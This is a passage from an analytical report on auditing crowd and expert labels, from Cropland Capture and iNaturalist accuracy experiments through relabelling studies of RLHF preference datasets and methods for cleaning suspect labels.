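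The wording of the question probably explains part of this. The game asked, "Is there any cropland in the red box?", and "no" is literally true of a picture of a cloud. The scoring may have reinforced the habit, because once enough people had answered "no" for a cloudy image, the next volunteer earned a point for the same answer and would naturally think it was correct. The CrowdWater players were just as reluctant to admit that they could not tell. The two experts found about 23 unusable pictures among the disputed ones, but players' reports had removed only three from the game, and 87% of the casual players had never pressed the report button.

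A split vote is good evidence that an item is hard, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it is easy. For example, of two chatbot answers about the dose of a medicine, the better-written one may give the wrong dose. Ten raters without medical training may all find the choice obvious and pick that answer. An auditor who sends only split votes to a specialist would then not send this pair.

Scores for individual volunteers have the same weakness. *Assessing quality of volunteer crowdsourcing contributions* (Salk, Sturn and colleagues, 2016), a companion study of the game, found that volunteers matched the majority 94.4% of the time and repeated their own earlier answer 96.5% of the time when they saw an image again. But among the 194 who had rated enough of the specialists' images for a comparison, agreement with the specialists ranged from 5% to 93%, and all of them agreed with the crowd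 more than with the specialists. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the specialists' images were unusually hard. However, agreement with the majority also predicted agreement with the specialists only weakly, accounting for about 11% of the variation between volunteers. A labelling firm that ranks its raters by how often they match their colleagues could easily promote the wrong people.

The volunteers may also have moved towards the crowd's answers. They changed an answer on a repeated image 38,344 times, and 54.7% of those changes were towards the majority view. Salk and colleagues interpret this as a sign of learning, but it could equally be conformity, because the only feedback came from the majority.

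They advise preparing a set of images with known answers before a project starts and showing them to every volunteer. The Cropland Capture team chose its images afterwards, and by then only 7% of volunteers had seen enough of them. The game's successor, Picture Pile, includes training and feedback based on expert-validated images, as Salk notes in an account of the project.

### When to stop asking

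Cropland Capture wasted a lot of its volunteers' limited time by collecting thousands of ratings for some images, although the median was 13. In *How many people need to classify the same image?*, Salk, Moltchanova and colleagues (2022) propose a rule for deciding when an image has enough ratings.

Let $p$ be the share of all potential volunteers who would say that an image contains cropland. Before any votes come in, $p$ could be almost anything. After $n_1$ people have said yes and $n_0$ have said no, Bayes' theorem gives a probability distribution for $p$:

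$$p \sim \text{Beta}\big(\tfrac{1}{2} + n_1,\ \tfrac{1}{2} + n_0\big).$$

The halves represent a weak starting assumption that a few votes soon outweigh. With each new vote the distribution becomes narrower, and the organiser checks whether it meets one of three conditions:

- If $p$ is above 0.8 with 95% probability, the image counts as cropland.
- If $p$ is below 0.2 with 95% probability, it counts as having no cropland.
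- If the middle 95% of the distribution lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the crowd is deadlocked and more votes are unlikely to help.

An image needs at least nine votes for a verdict, and nine are enough only if they are unanimous. A five-to-five split is enough to declare a deadlock. Each dissenting vote greatly increases the number of votes needed for a verdict, and an image with four dissenters would need 36 votes on the other side. In practice, an organiser can stop collecting votes on an image at the fourth dissent and pass it to an expert.

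Salk and colleagues replayed the Cropland Capture votes in order and applied the rule to each image. Just over half the images finished in the minimum number of votes. Deadlocks took longer to establish, about 17 votes on average. Of all the ratings, 59.4% were unnecessary, so the same effort could have covered $1/(1-0.594)$, or about 2.46 times as many images. More votes would have changed the category of fewer than 1% of the finished images, and would have switched none between cropland and no cropland.

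Salk and colleagues did not use the specialists' answers, and in their simulations an outcome is "correct" if it matches the crowd's underlying leaning. The rule therefore works fastest on the images that should worry an auditor most, those that nearly everyone gets wrong in the same way. If 95% of the people who give a definite answer would say "no" to a field hidden by cloud, the chance that the first nine all say "no" is $0.95^9$, or 63%, and the image then leaves the game as settled.

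Astronomers have reached similar conclusions about how soon opinion settles. *Radio Galaxy Zoo*, a project in which volunteers match radio signals with galaxies, began with 20 votes per image and cut this to five for simple ones. *Radio Galaxy Zoo Data Release 1* (2024) notes that when the first few volunteers disagree, the disagreement generally persists as more people vote. Another project now uses a model called Zoobot to help decide when to stop collecting votes on an image. According to *Galaxy Zoo* (2025), 65% of the images that volunteers saw after Zoobot was introduced were retired with fewer than ten votes, and another 528 were retired without any.

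For feedback labels, a stopping rule is mainly useful for finding the pairs that divide people. A developer could do this cheaply by collecting a few votes on each sampled pair. A developer who wants to estimate the accuracy of a batch should still get more for the money from votes on new pairs.

### Tests since 2023

More recent studies report much higher accuracy than Cropland Capture, often above 95%, but most of them measure it on items where the crowd agreed or where experts had already done some filtering.

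The test with the best reference answers used photographs of French farmland. Orduna-Cabrera, Sandoval-Gastelum and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Use of Street-Level Imagery and Deep Learning*, had about 600 Picture Pile volunteers name the crop in 10,776 photographs, mostly taken from roads. They then checked the answers against France's official register of land parcels, which was compiled independently of the photographs. The crowd matched the register 98.7% of the time, but this figure covers only the roughly 2,000 photographs that had at least eight votes, with at least five for the same crop. It is weak evidence about the other four-fifths. The crowd was also less accurate on rare crops, and four of the five fields it called sorghum were maize according to the register.

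These volunteers had seven categories to choose from, so they were less likely to agree on the wrong crop by chance. Salk and colleagues make the same point in their paper on stopping rules about a wildlife project with 21 possible mammals, where nine matching answers were right 99% of the time. Raters who compare two chatbot answers have only two options, so each match between them is weaker evidence that they chose correctly.

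Selecting which cases to count can raise an agreement rate. In *A framework for assessing reliability of observer annotations of aerial wildlife imagery* (2025), volunteers and experts agreed 99.4% of the time on whether a bird in an aerial photograph was a duck, a goose or a crane. That rate covers only birds that both groups had marked in the same place, and their marks matched in 81% of cases.

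Strong agreement among volunteers does seem to predict agreement with experts in some tasks. *Blobs and Blurs* (2026) compared volunteers with experts on whether faint galaxies have a bright nucleus. When at least 84% of the volunteers agreed, their answer always matched the experts'. However, all of these galaxies were already in the experts' final catalogue, so the volunteers did not have to deal with clouds or failed downloads. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (2024), the crowd matched the experts' consensus on 96% of the clips where at least 80% of the crowd agreed. The clips that divided the crowd also tended to divide the experts, with a correlation of 0.70. So agreement can measure difficulty fairly well in some tasks, but an auditor has to check some items on which the raters agreed to find out whether a given labelling task is one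 of them.

A majority vote is not always the best way to combine judgments. In *Citizen scientists reliably count endangered Galápagos marine iguanas from drone images* (2025), 20 or 30 volunteers searched each image for iguanas. Counting an iguana as present when at least five volunteers saw one matched the experts on 97% to 98% of images, compared with 93% to 97% for a majority vote. About 90% of the images contained no iguana, so always answering "none" would have scored about 90%. People overlook a grey lizard on grey rock more often than they imagine one. The same may well be true of factual errors in chatbot answers. If three out of ten re-judges say that an answer contains a false claim, somebody should check what they found before accepting the majority's verdict.

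Training helps, though studies do not always show that it makes people more accurate. *Practice makes the expert* (2023) reports that trained volunteers who classified plant growth stages in photographs agreed with each other as often as experts did for most stages. It also reports that they agreed more often than untrained volunteers did on flowers and fruit. The study measured agreement within each group, so volunteers who had all learned the same mistake from their trainers would also have appeared to improve.

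Nearly all of these studies treat the experts' answers as correct. *Quantifying effectiveness and best practices for bumblebee identification from photographs* (2024) warns that this may be a mistake, because few researchers have measured how often experts misidentify a species from a picture. Studies that compared experts with each other found frequent disagreement. The two Cropland Capture specialists gave the same answer on two-thirds of their images, and the ultrasound experts were unanimous on barely half of their test clips. An audit that relies on specialists should have at least two of them judge some of the same items separately, so that the developer can see how doubtful the reference answers are.

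## Sample checks on working map and nature platforms

In the CrowdWater and Cropland Capture studies, experts looked mainly at disputed or difficult pictures, so neither study could give an error rate for the whole collection. iNaturalist, a website and app where people post photographs of wild plants and animals, has come closer to a proper audit. Since January 2024, its staff have repeatedly drawn random samples of its records and asked experienced users to identify them again.

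An iNaturalist record starts with a photograph or sound recording and usually a suggested name. Other users then agree with that name or propose another. Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues explain in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data* that a record normally becomes "Research Grade" once it has a date, a place and at least two identifications, more than two-thirds of which agree on the species. Anyone may identify, and an expert's vote counts the same as a beginner's. Records that still lack agreement are labelled "Needs ID". Research Grade records with an open licence go to GBIF, an international database that many biologists use. The crowd has therefore already checked each Research Grade record, and the sample checks measure how well it did so.

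### How the check works

For the first round, staff drew 1,000 records at random and looked for people to validate them. iNaturalist's rules, published beforehand, required each candidate to have made at least three "improving identifications" of the species or group in question. An identification is improving if it was the first to propose a name that the community later accepted. Say one user calls a photograph a butterfly, another calls it a red admiral and a third agrees with the second. The first two users have each made an improving identification for butterflies, but only the second has made one for red admirals.

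Staff aimed for five validators per record and asked them for the most exact name they could justify. They then compared the answers with the name the record had carried when they drew the sample:

- A record is correct if the validators give the same name or a more exact one.
- It is incorrect if they name something else, or if they give a broader name and add that the evidence doesn't support the exact one.
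- It is uncertain if they give a broader name without objecting to the exact one, if they contradict each other, or if nobody suitable replies.

For example, if a photograph is filed as a red admiral and the checker answers "painted lady", the record is marked incorrect. If the checker answers "a butterfly, but I can't tell which", it is marked uncertain. iNaturalist publishes accuracy as the share of records that are correct, so uncertain records lower the figure.

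| Round | Records drawn | Validators' experience had to come from | Research Grade records correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1,000 | Anywhere | 95% |
| February 2024 | 1,000 | The same continent | 97% |
| March 2024 | 10,000 | The same continent | 95% |
| May 2024 | 10,000 | The same country, with rare exceptions | 95% |
| December 2025 | 10,000 | The same country | 91% |

iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) reports that validators had assessed 22,000 records after four rounds, 12,464 of them Research Grade. In the second round, 79% of Needs ID records were correct, compared with 97% of Research Grade ones. Agreement between users is evidently a useful sign of accuracy on this site. The gap doesn't show how much the second identification contributes, though, because easy species attract agreement sooner and the validators could see which records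 were already Research Grade.

The individual mistakes were as useful as the accuracy rate. iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* (2024) describes the 13 incorrect Research Grade records from the first round. In eight, the validators named a different organism. In three, they thought the name was more specific than the photograph could support. The other two each combined photographs of unrelated organisms, so no single name could be right. From those two cases, staff estimated that the site held about 350,000 such records, and they added a new quality flag to catch them. With only two cases, the 95% interval would run from roughly 40,000 to 1.3 million, but staff didn't need an exact number to see that the flag was worth adding. An auditor of feedback labels should likewise read the failed items as well as count them.

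### The fall to 91%

*Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.5* (2025) reports that 91% of iNaturalist's Research Grade records were correct, 8% uncertain and 1% incorrect. The apparent decline in this December 2025 result is probably not real, as the incorrect share was no higher than the 2% found in the first round. Staff had contacted about 1,000 fewer people than before, and they attribute the uncertain records to a shortage of qualified validators. They think many of these records are almost certainly correct.

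Accuracy in the latest round was between 91% and 99%, depending on how many of the uncertain records were right. Those records are likely to be harder than average, judging by the first round. Of the 14 uncertain Research Grade records in that round, only three lacked a validator. In seven, the validators could not confirm the exact name, and in four they contradicted each other, mostly over whether the photograph was good enough to rule out a similar species. If four-fifths of the uncertain records in the latest round were right, about the rate for Needs ID records, overall accuracy would be about 97%.

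The same problem arises whenever people may skip an item. Partway through the first round, when 68% of the whole sample had been reviewed, the limits were 60% and 98%, too far apart to be much use. An auditor who lets re-judges skip difficult pairs of answers should report both limits and follow up on the missing judgments, since leaving those pairs out would make the batch look better than it is.

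How sure validators must be before they give a name also matters. Before the first round, iNaturalist advised them to give one if they were 99.99% sure, but the report on the results mentions about 99%. Two validators could agree on how likely a blurred butterfly was to be a red admiral and still give answers that count differently, because one was more cautious.

### Who qualifies as a validator

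Many participants thought three improving identifications was too low a requirement. Scott Loarie, who reports on the experiments for iNaturalist, conceded that someone could meet it by luck, for instance by calling 1,000 unknown insects honey bees and being right three times. Identifications of one's own photographs also count.

Identifiers' past accuracy on iNaturalist appears to help predict whether a record is correct. In 2017 iNaturalist compared about 3,000 records with experts' identifications. For the people who had named each record, it counted past successes (improving identifications) and failures (names that the community rejected) with that kind of organism. In the statistical model iNaturalist fitted to the results, a record was 99% likely to be correct if its identifiers had a combined 200 successes and no failures, and 62% likely if they had ten of each. The rule for choosing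 validators counts only successes, so someone with three successes and thirty failures would qualify.

The community also decides what counts as a success. One commenter on the 2017 results pointed out that if most users give a species the wrong name, whoever suggests that name first will win their support, while the specialist who corrects it is outvoted. A participant in the third round noticed a related problem. Staff choose validators by the name a record already has, so if users have wrongly given a beetle an exact species name, only people who have used that name successfully before qualify to check it. A specialist who always stops at the genus, because they think nobody can identify the species of such beetles from a photograph, won't qualify.

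Known-answer items would have tested the validators without relying on the community's opinion, but iNaturalist did not use any.

Matching people to records by country has helped, but a large country can have many species that a person doesn't know. In *Add geographical boundaries for accuracy experiments (Experiment 0.6)*, a request on the site's forum during a sixth round in early 2026, a user from Tasmania describes receiving records of plants and animals from all over Australia, most of them unfamiliar. Such users can only give broad names, which adds to the uncertain records.

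### Blind and open review

Validators used the site's ordinary identification page, where they could see a record's existing name, who had suggested it, and other validators' answers. Participants have objected to this since the first round.

iNaturalist bases its defence on how seldom the validators contradicted each other. In its report on the second round, iNaturalist puts the rate at 1.6% in the first round and 1.2% in the second. Staff accept that open review may hide some disagreement. But each record had four validations on average, so if one person made a mistake, about three others had also looked at the record. They conclude that the error from imperfect validators is probably close to zero, and they see no reason why it should raise the estimate and not lower it.

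The objection is that four validators provide four checks only if they judge separately. A validator who is unsure may see that three respected users agree on a name and click "Agree". After the third round, iNaturalist (2024) acknowledged a continuing suspicion that some validators confirmed species they could not have identified themselves. If every validator followed the name on the screen, they would never disagree, and every record would be counted as correct. Following the existing name probably also inflates the accuracy estimate, because it counts wrong records as correct. Suppose 8% of names are wrong and the validators let half of them through. iNaturalist would then report 96% accuracy instead of 92%, and the validators would hardly disagree.

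The conflict rate looks low. If four people make rare, independent errors, a record shows a conflict whenever one of them is wrong, so a rate of 1.6% means that each person errs on about 0.4% of records. In a discussion that began with *obs jakob and wouter have ID'd*, Loarie (2017) put his own error rate at 3%, based on how often the community had rejected names that he was the first to suggest. Four independent people with that error rate would conflict on about 11% of records. Part of the difference must come from people making fewer errors, since checking a name is easier than finding one and many records show easily recognized species such as mallards and monarch butterflies. Copying would also lower the conflict rate, and we can't tell from that rate alone how much of the difference is due to each.

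The same discussion includes a small example of corrections hiding disagreement. Loarie had found that two prolific users contradicted each other on only two of the 3,598 records they had both identified. One of them replied that there had been more than ten contradictions, but that he had changed his identification wherever he was clearly wrong. He had now changed the last two as well. These changes were good for the records, but anyone who counted disagreements afterwards would have found none. An auditor therefore needs to save each person's first answer before anyone can revise it.

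iNaturalist has also tried blind review. In 2017 it recruited experts and gave them a version of the identification page that hid what the community thought. The first results appear in iNaturalist's *Identification Quality Experiment update*. Among 1,156 expert identifications, 88% matched the existing name or refined it, 8% named something different, and 4% were broader, which iNaturalist counted as a sign that the existing name was too exact. At about 3,000 identifications, staff reported that 92% of records were correct. That equals the earlier 88% and 4% combined, so the later count may no longer have treated an over-exact name as an error.

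Blind reviewers judged 12% of records incorrect, compared with 5% in the whole sample of the first open round, but this does not necessarily mean that they found more of the observers' mistakes. Both samples included records below Research Grade, but the blind trial's was not random. One expert reported seeing a great many red spruces, and another kept getting American coots. Some of the mistakes were also the experts' own. The page hid observers' notes along with their identifications, so an expert might name the laurel sumac in a photograph when the observer had meant the California brittlebush next to it. One botanist usually made no errors in 50 identifications but made two or three when working blind, and eventually gave up. Another expert blamed misclicks and a tablet that cropped the photographs, and advised iNaturalist to test every expert on records with known answers.

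A spider specialist in the trial suggested hiding only other people's identifications. On iNaturalist, even that can hide evidence, because the observer saw the living animal and may have identified it from details the photograph doesn't show. With feedback labels, an auditor can hide the rater's choice without hiding any evidence, unless the rater looked something up or left a comment.

Reading the earlier labels before reviewing a record biases an estimate of how often those labels are wrong. Some iNaturalist users think blind review is overrated, and one argued that taxonomists who examine museum specimens can read the earlier labels and nobody complains. That is reasonable when the aim is to correct a collection, because the next curator wants the best available name and an earlier expert's opinion helps.

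A participant in the first round proposed a test of how strongly existing names influence people: have one group identify a set of difficult records blind, let another group see the earlier identifications, and compare the results. A developer could do the same for feedback labels with little extra work, by splitting a sample of pairs at random and showing the original choice to half of the re-judges.

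### What an average leaves out

The average accuracy of 95% describes the typical iNaturalist record, which is easy to identify because a few common species make up much of the data and nearly everyone recognizes them. Accuracy may be different for the other species, which are often the ones researchers care about.

After the first two rounds, the combined sample of 1,109 Research Grade records had an accuracy of 96%, with a 95% interval from 94% to 97%. Only 19 of those records were fungi, and the interval for their accuracy ran from 74% to 100%. Five were African insects from species with fewer than 1,000 records on the site. Three of those five were correct, an accuracy of 60% with an interval from 15% to 95%. The sample had no records of still rarer African insects.

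Larger samples helped with some groups. The first round of 10,000 put accuracy for common European fungi at 81%, with an interval from 68% to 91%, so it is very probably below the site's average. After the fourth round, however, the estimates for every rare group were still too imprecise for iNaturalist to be confident in them. The more than 18,600 Research Grade records assessed by December 2025 included 74 rare North American insects, with an accuracy of 76% and an interval from 64% to 85%.

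About one record in every 250 is of a rare North American insect. For a margin of error of five percentage points either way, iNaturalist would need about 250 of these insects, and a simple random sample would have to include more than 60,000 Research Grade records to find that many. Choosing 250 directly would take far less work, and Loarie has said that the site will probably have to target rare species in this way. One participant suggested a compromise in which common species have a lower chance of selection, so that a sample of 10,000 might contain five mallards instead of 25. The organiser can still calculate the overall average by giving the under-sampled records more weight, as long as each record's chance of selection is known.

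Feedback labels are also spread unevenly across topics and languages. A developer could find that 95% of the labels in a random sample are correct and still know almost nothing about label accuracy for prompts on drug interactions or prompts in Swahili, because the sample included only a few of them. If errors on those prompts would be especially harmful, the auditor has to sample them separately.

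### Checks by specialists

Specialists who examine one group of organisms often find far more errors than iNaturalist's average suggests. *From citizen to scientist* compares the community's names for 300 ant records from the Balearic Islands with an expert's identifications. At species level, 69.91% were right. This is compatible with an average of 95% for the whole site, because ants are hard to identify from photographs and a few hundred records barely affect that average. The lower figure is much more relevant to somebody studying Balearic ants.

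Other specialists have checked records that a computer flagged as suspicious. *Introducing the iNaturalist Geomodel* describes a model that predicts where each species lives. Staff sent the 223 most unlikely dragonfly records to an expert, who found that 197 of them (88%) had the wrong name. Another expert checked the 365 most unlikely of half a million hoverfly records and rejected 267. This method finds errors efficiently, but it can't be used to estimate the site's overall error rate. The dragonfly records were the 0.01% that the model rated least likely, and the model would not flag a dragonfly misidentified as a species that is plausible for the area. Similarly, a developer who reviews only the labels that a reward model rates as unlikely would find some of the errors but could not estimate the total.

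A study of Western Australian plants by Mesaglio and colleagues (2025) shows that specialists can improve records even when the names are already correct. The state has about 11,000 described native species of vascular plants and no complete published guide to them. According to Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia*, a concentrated effort by experts increased the number of Research Grade records by 250% and refined more than 2,400 broad identifications to species. A record filed as "flowering plants" may be correct but of little use to a botanist. iNaturalist therefore measures precision separately from accuracy, by dividing 1 by the number of species the name could cover. In its first round, average precision was 99% for Research Grade records but 75% once Needs ID records were included.

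The 250% increase shows more agreement but does not directly measure accuracy, since a record can reach Research Grade as soon as one expert confirms its existing name. Confirmation by a botanist who knows the local plants is still better evidence that the name is correct than a casual click.

### Records that get no attention

The great advantage of random sampling is that someone is asked to look at obscure records. Ordinary review on an open platform depends on who happens to see a record, as with the wrongly labelled golf course on Wikimapia. Goodchild and Li suggest that nobody corrected that entry partly because the site gave awards mainly for adding places, so users had little reason to check old ones. A second entry for the golf club appeared in the right place in late 2011, perhaps because the researchers had drawn attention to the case, but the wrong entry remained.

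A checker who didn't know the area could have found the error in a few minutes. The description mentioned rolling foothills and views of the Pacific, which the course on the map doesn't have, and the street address belonged to the other course. A random sample gives an entry like this the same chance of being checked as a famous landmark, though the sample still has to be large enough to include some of these entries.

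PhotoMappers, an American disaster-mapping project, checks its volunteers' work more systematically. Since 2017 its volunteers have searched social media and news sites for photographs of floods, fires and storm damage, and worked out the locations from road signs, shop names and the shape of the land. During Hurricane Ian in 2022 they placed 457 pictures in three days. *A Decade of PhotoMappers* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage workflow. In one stage, an administrative team reviews the location, relevance and other details of the records before emergency managers use them. Because the volunteers work from a screen, the reviewers can examine the same evidence.

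This kind of vetting is meant to correct the map. Counting the locations that the team changes would also give an error rate but, as in the CrowdWater study, would miss shared errors. To find those, somebody would have to recheck a random sample of the approved pictures, ideally without seeing the approved location.

Li and colleagues also used the archive to test automatic methods that matched each photograph against street-level and satellite images of possible places. The methods ranked the right place first for 41% of photographs and in the top ten for 69%. The share ranked first varied from 25% to 65% depending on the year. Li and colleagues recommend that models propose candidate places and that people decide the doubtful or important cases. This would save volunteers a lot of searching, but they would see a suggested answer before forming their own view, which carries the same risk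 as open review on iNaturalist.

### Why more editors or more time may not be the cause

In OpenStreetMap, positions improve with the number of editors, up to about 13, but people chose which features to edit. Features with many editors are probably in busy places, where there may also be better images to trace and more mappers who know the streets, so the extra editors may explain only part of the improvement. Positions may stop improving after about 13 editors because they are by then about as good as the source allows. Goodchild and Li note that if a satellite image is slightly out of place, every position that people trace from it will be out of place by a similar amount, and additional editors using the same image would not correct that.

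iNaturalist's data raise a similar puzzle about time. In *Accuracy Experiment*, a discussion on the site's forum, a user pointed out that in the sixth round, incorrect and uncertain identifications were more common among recent records than among old ones. Several explanations fit. Newer users may be less skilled, or people may now be photographing more difficult species. Old records have also had years in which somebody could correct them, whereas those from early 2026 had been online for only a few weeks. Another user thought the pattern was mostly noise, since some years contributed fewer than 50 records.

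To tell these explanations apart, staff would have to compare records of the same age from different years, using the names those records had at the time. Developers could do this more easily with feedback labels. They can keep every original label with its date, draw equal samples from each month's work, and assign re-judges at random, so that a change in the agreement rate is less likely to come from a change in who was checking.

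## Studies that label preference data a second time

Developers have compared raters' judgements since the early days of RLHF, but mostly to choose raters rather than to check finished labels. For example, OpenAI hired people to label answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it described in a 2022 paper. Coyne notes that the company held it against candidates if they agreed with its own researchers less than 75% of the time. Raters who pass such a test will often agree with the researchers, including on some pairs where the researchers are wrong.

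*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives early rates of agreement among raters: 76% for OpenAI, which had selected its raters partly for agreeing with each other, and 63% for Anthropic. Wu, however, describes Anthropic's 63% as agreement between researchers and raters. The difference matters because only a comparison with the researchers could reveal a mistake that the raters shared. Both figures are out of date, since the models of that time wrote much weaker answers than today's.

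### Relabelling Anthropic's public dataset

Much of the newer evidence comes from a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. It contains about 170,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as chosen. As part of the experiment on swapped answers, Wu had 50 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, compare 20 of these pairs each. They saw only the conversation and the two answers, in random order. Their choices matched the original labels 56.1% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

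This does not mean that 44% of the labels are wrong, because the new raters also made mistakes. By the agreement formula, if the new raters were right 60% of the time, the original labels were right about 80% of the time. That estimate falls to 65% if the new raters were right 70% of the time, and to 60% if they were right 80% of the time. Without known-answer items, nobody can tell which estimate is closest. Wu also used only short answers, which may have given raters less information to judge by.

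People who knew the dataset well also disagreed with many of its labels. For *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), Yeh, Wang and colleagues had three members of their lab relabel 160 pairs, and let them mark both answers as good or both as bad. On 25% of the pairs, the majority preferred the answer that the original rater had rejected. With a sample this small, the rate for the whole dataset could be from 19% to 32%. On another 25%, the majority thought both answers were bad. The original raters had to pick one because they couldn't mark both as bad.

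It can be hard to say who was wrong about a disputed label. In one example, a user who has been asking for date ideas says that board games are a great one. The chosen answer offers to help invent a new board game, while the rejected answer suggests other activities. Yeh and colleagues call the label a clear mistake, but the user's question was "Are there any others you'd recommend?", which could just as well mean other board games.

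The lab members may also have known the original labels. Their options included "chosen is better" and "rejected is better", and the procedure as described includes no step to hide which response was which. Because they were working on a study of unreliable feedback, they may have expected to find errors.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) compared new raters with each other. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs from the same dataset, with two students per pair. The two students gave the same answer (A, B or no preference) for 59% of pairs and chose opposite winners for 19%.

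The same students also scored each answer from 1 to 5 on a different occasion. A student's scores implied the same preference as their direct choice only 60% of the time, barely more often than two different students agreed with each other. Much of the disagreement in these data may therefore come from individuals who are unsure or whose answer depends on how the question is asked.

There is similar evidence for images. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some images again after six months, and the two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54. Weighted kappa penalises large differences more than small ones. If raters often fail to match their own earlier judgements, a second rater probably won't match them much better.

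### When experts check the public's votes

Agreement is much higher in some other projects. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a site where people compare programs written by AI models and can run them before voting. The project drew 470 sessions at random and gave them to two programmers with more than five years' experience. Without seeing the original votes, the programmers had to run all the code and judge each comparison within ten minutes. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time.

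These three rates are enough to estimate everyone's accuracy with the three-judge version of the agreement formula. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.608, 0.720 and 0.664. If $a$ is the accuracy of the public's votes,

$$(2a-1)^2 = \frac{0.608 \times 0.720}{0.664} \approx 0.659,$$

so $a$ is about 91%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The same method puts the experts at 87% and 94%.

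The calculation assumes that each comparison has a correct answer, that the judges had only two options, and that they didn't share errors. The two-option assumption is probably close enough here, because the published kappas, from 0.61 to 0.72, imply that two people would agree by chance about half the time, as they would with two equally popular options. If the public and the experts were all drawn to attractive programs with hidden bugs, however, they would share errors and their votes would be less accurate than they seem. With a shared error of $k = 0.05$ between each pair of judges, the value used in the earlier example, the estimate for the public falls to 84%.

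Experts also largely agreed with the public in *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), which asks people to compare animations of a human figure made of dots. Two researchers re-judged 150 comparisons without seeing the original votes and agreed with the public on 84% to 89% of them. They agreed with each other more often, on about 95%, so a second expert's agreement with the first may add little independent evidence.

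Experts do not always agree. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), at least two researchers judged each of 3,888 pairs of research ideas written by AI models. Their agreement on overall quality was 56.8%. Nobody can quickly find out whether a research idea will succeed, whereas programmers can run a program to see whether it works.

Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, was much more critical of public voting. It examined 500 votes on LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbot answers, and disagreed with 52% of them. In one plainly wrong vote, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area. The 52% figure is harder to interpret, because Surge AI does not explain how it chose the votes or who judged them, and it has a commercial reason to criticise unpaid voting.

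*SciArena* (2025) collects researchers' votes on AI answers about scientific literature. Three of its authors reviewed 150 votes. They could see each recorded vote while judging whether it was acceptable, and they had a separate category for votes where another choice would also have been reasonable. That category separates toss-ups from clear mistakes, which a simple count of disagreements would count the same way.

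### How ties and filters change the result

Agreement rates vary between studies partly because the studies count ties differently. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares a developer's trained annotators with people hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers and could call the two answers equally good. They gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the rest, one group preferred an answer and the other called it a tie. The agreement rate is 70% if those cases count as disagreements, and 95.5% if only opposite verdicts do.

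Jha (2026) found an even larger effect in *Whose Gold?*, which studied MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. When the two experts disagree, the analyst needs a rule to decide which response counts as the experts' choice. Jha tried several rules. The crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners on 2.5% of pairs under one rule and on 29.8% under another. An auditor who picks the rule after seeing the data could therefore make the same labels look either excellent or poor.

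To avoid the problem, Jha looked separately at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and experts gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. These pairs are probably easier than average, since the two experts disagreed on half of the full dataset.

Despite these differences, both groups' labels ranked the six AI models in the dataset in the same order. Disagreements on individual pairs can cancel out in an average, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that the labels are accurate. Jha also calculates that with ten models, there would be an 86% probability that switching from one group to the other changes the ranking. Jha expects the choice of raters to affect reward models too, because they learn from individual labels, but did not test this.

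Filtering can raise agreement a lot. Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference, one of the largest public datasets with several raters per item, has 40,476 pairs, each labeled by three to five independent annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for these pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students reached only 0.43 on a similar measure.

Nvidia's annotators had to meet stricter requirements, such as a relevant degree for science questions, which probably explains some of the difference. But Wang and colleagues also filtered the data. They dropped a pair if any annotator thought neither answer was valid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart.

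Suppose five people score a pair on the project's scale, where $-3$ means the first answer is much better and $+3$ means the second is. They give $-2$, $-2$, $-1$, $+2$ and $+3$. The filter removes the last two scores. The remaining three nearly agree, and the dataset records that the first answer is better, although two of the five people preferred the second. This may be a sensible way to build a training set, but an auditor can't learn from the 0.89 how often a new annotator would agree with the labels.

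In the students' data, weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72 when Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements, even though nobody had judged any pair again.

Removing annotators instead of pairs can change the labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent annotators, and the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If careless annotators had only added random noise, one would expect fewer verdicts to change. An auditor should therefore report agreement on a random sample before any filtering, and state separately what the filter removed.

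### Whether to remove or flip suspect labels

When a second judgement casts doubt on a label, a developer can remove the pair from the training data or flip the label, making the rejected answer the chosen one. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 automated cleaning methods on four public datasets. None of the methods had people judge the pairs again, so the study is evidence about what to do with a suspect label, but not about how well people can find one.

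Some of the methods used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to score both answers. Others used reward models, either models trained on the dataset itself or a group of six public ones that voted on each label. The rest applied simpler rules, such as keeping the more complex prompts. Yeh and Li trained the same language model, Llama 3 8B, on each original dataset and each cleaned version, then used a separate reward model to score the trained models' answers.

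The most consistent method treated a label as suspect if most of the six reward models preferred the rejected answer. These are the average scores, with higher ones better:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public dataset | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
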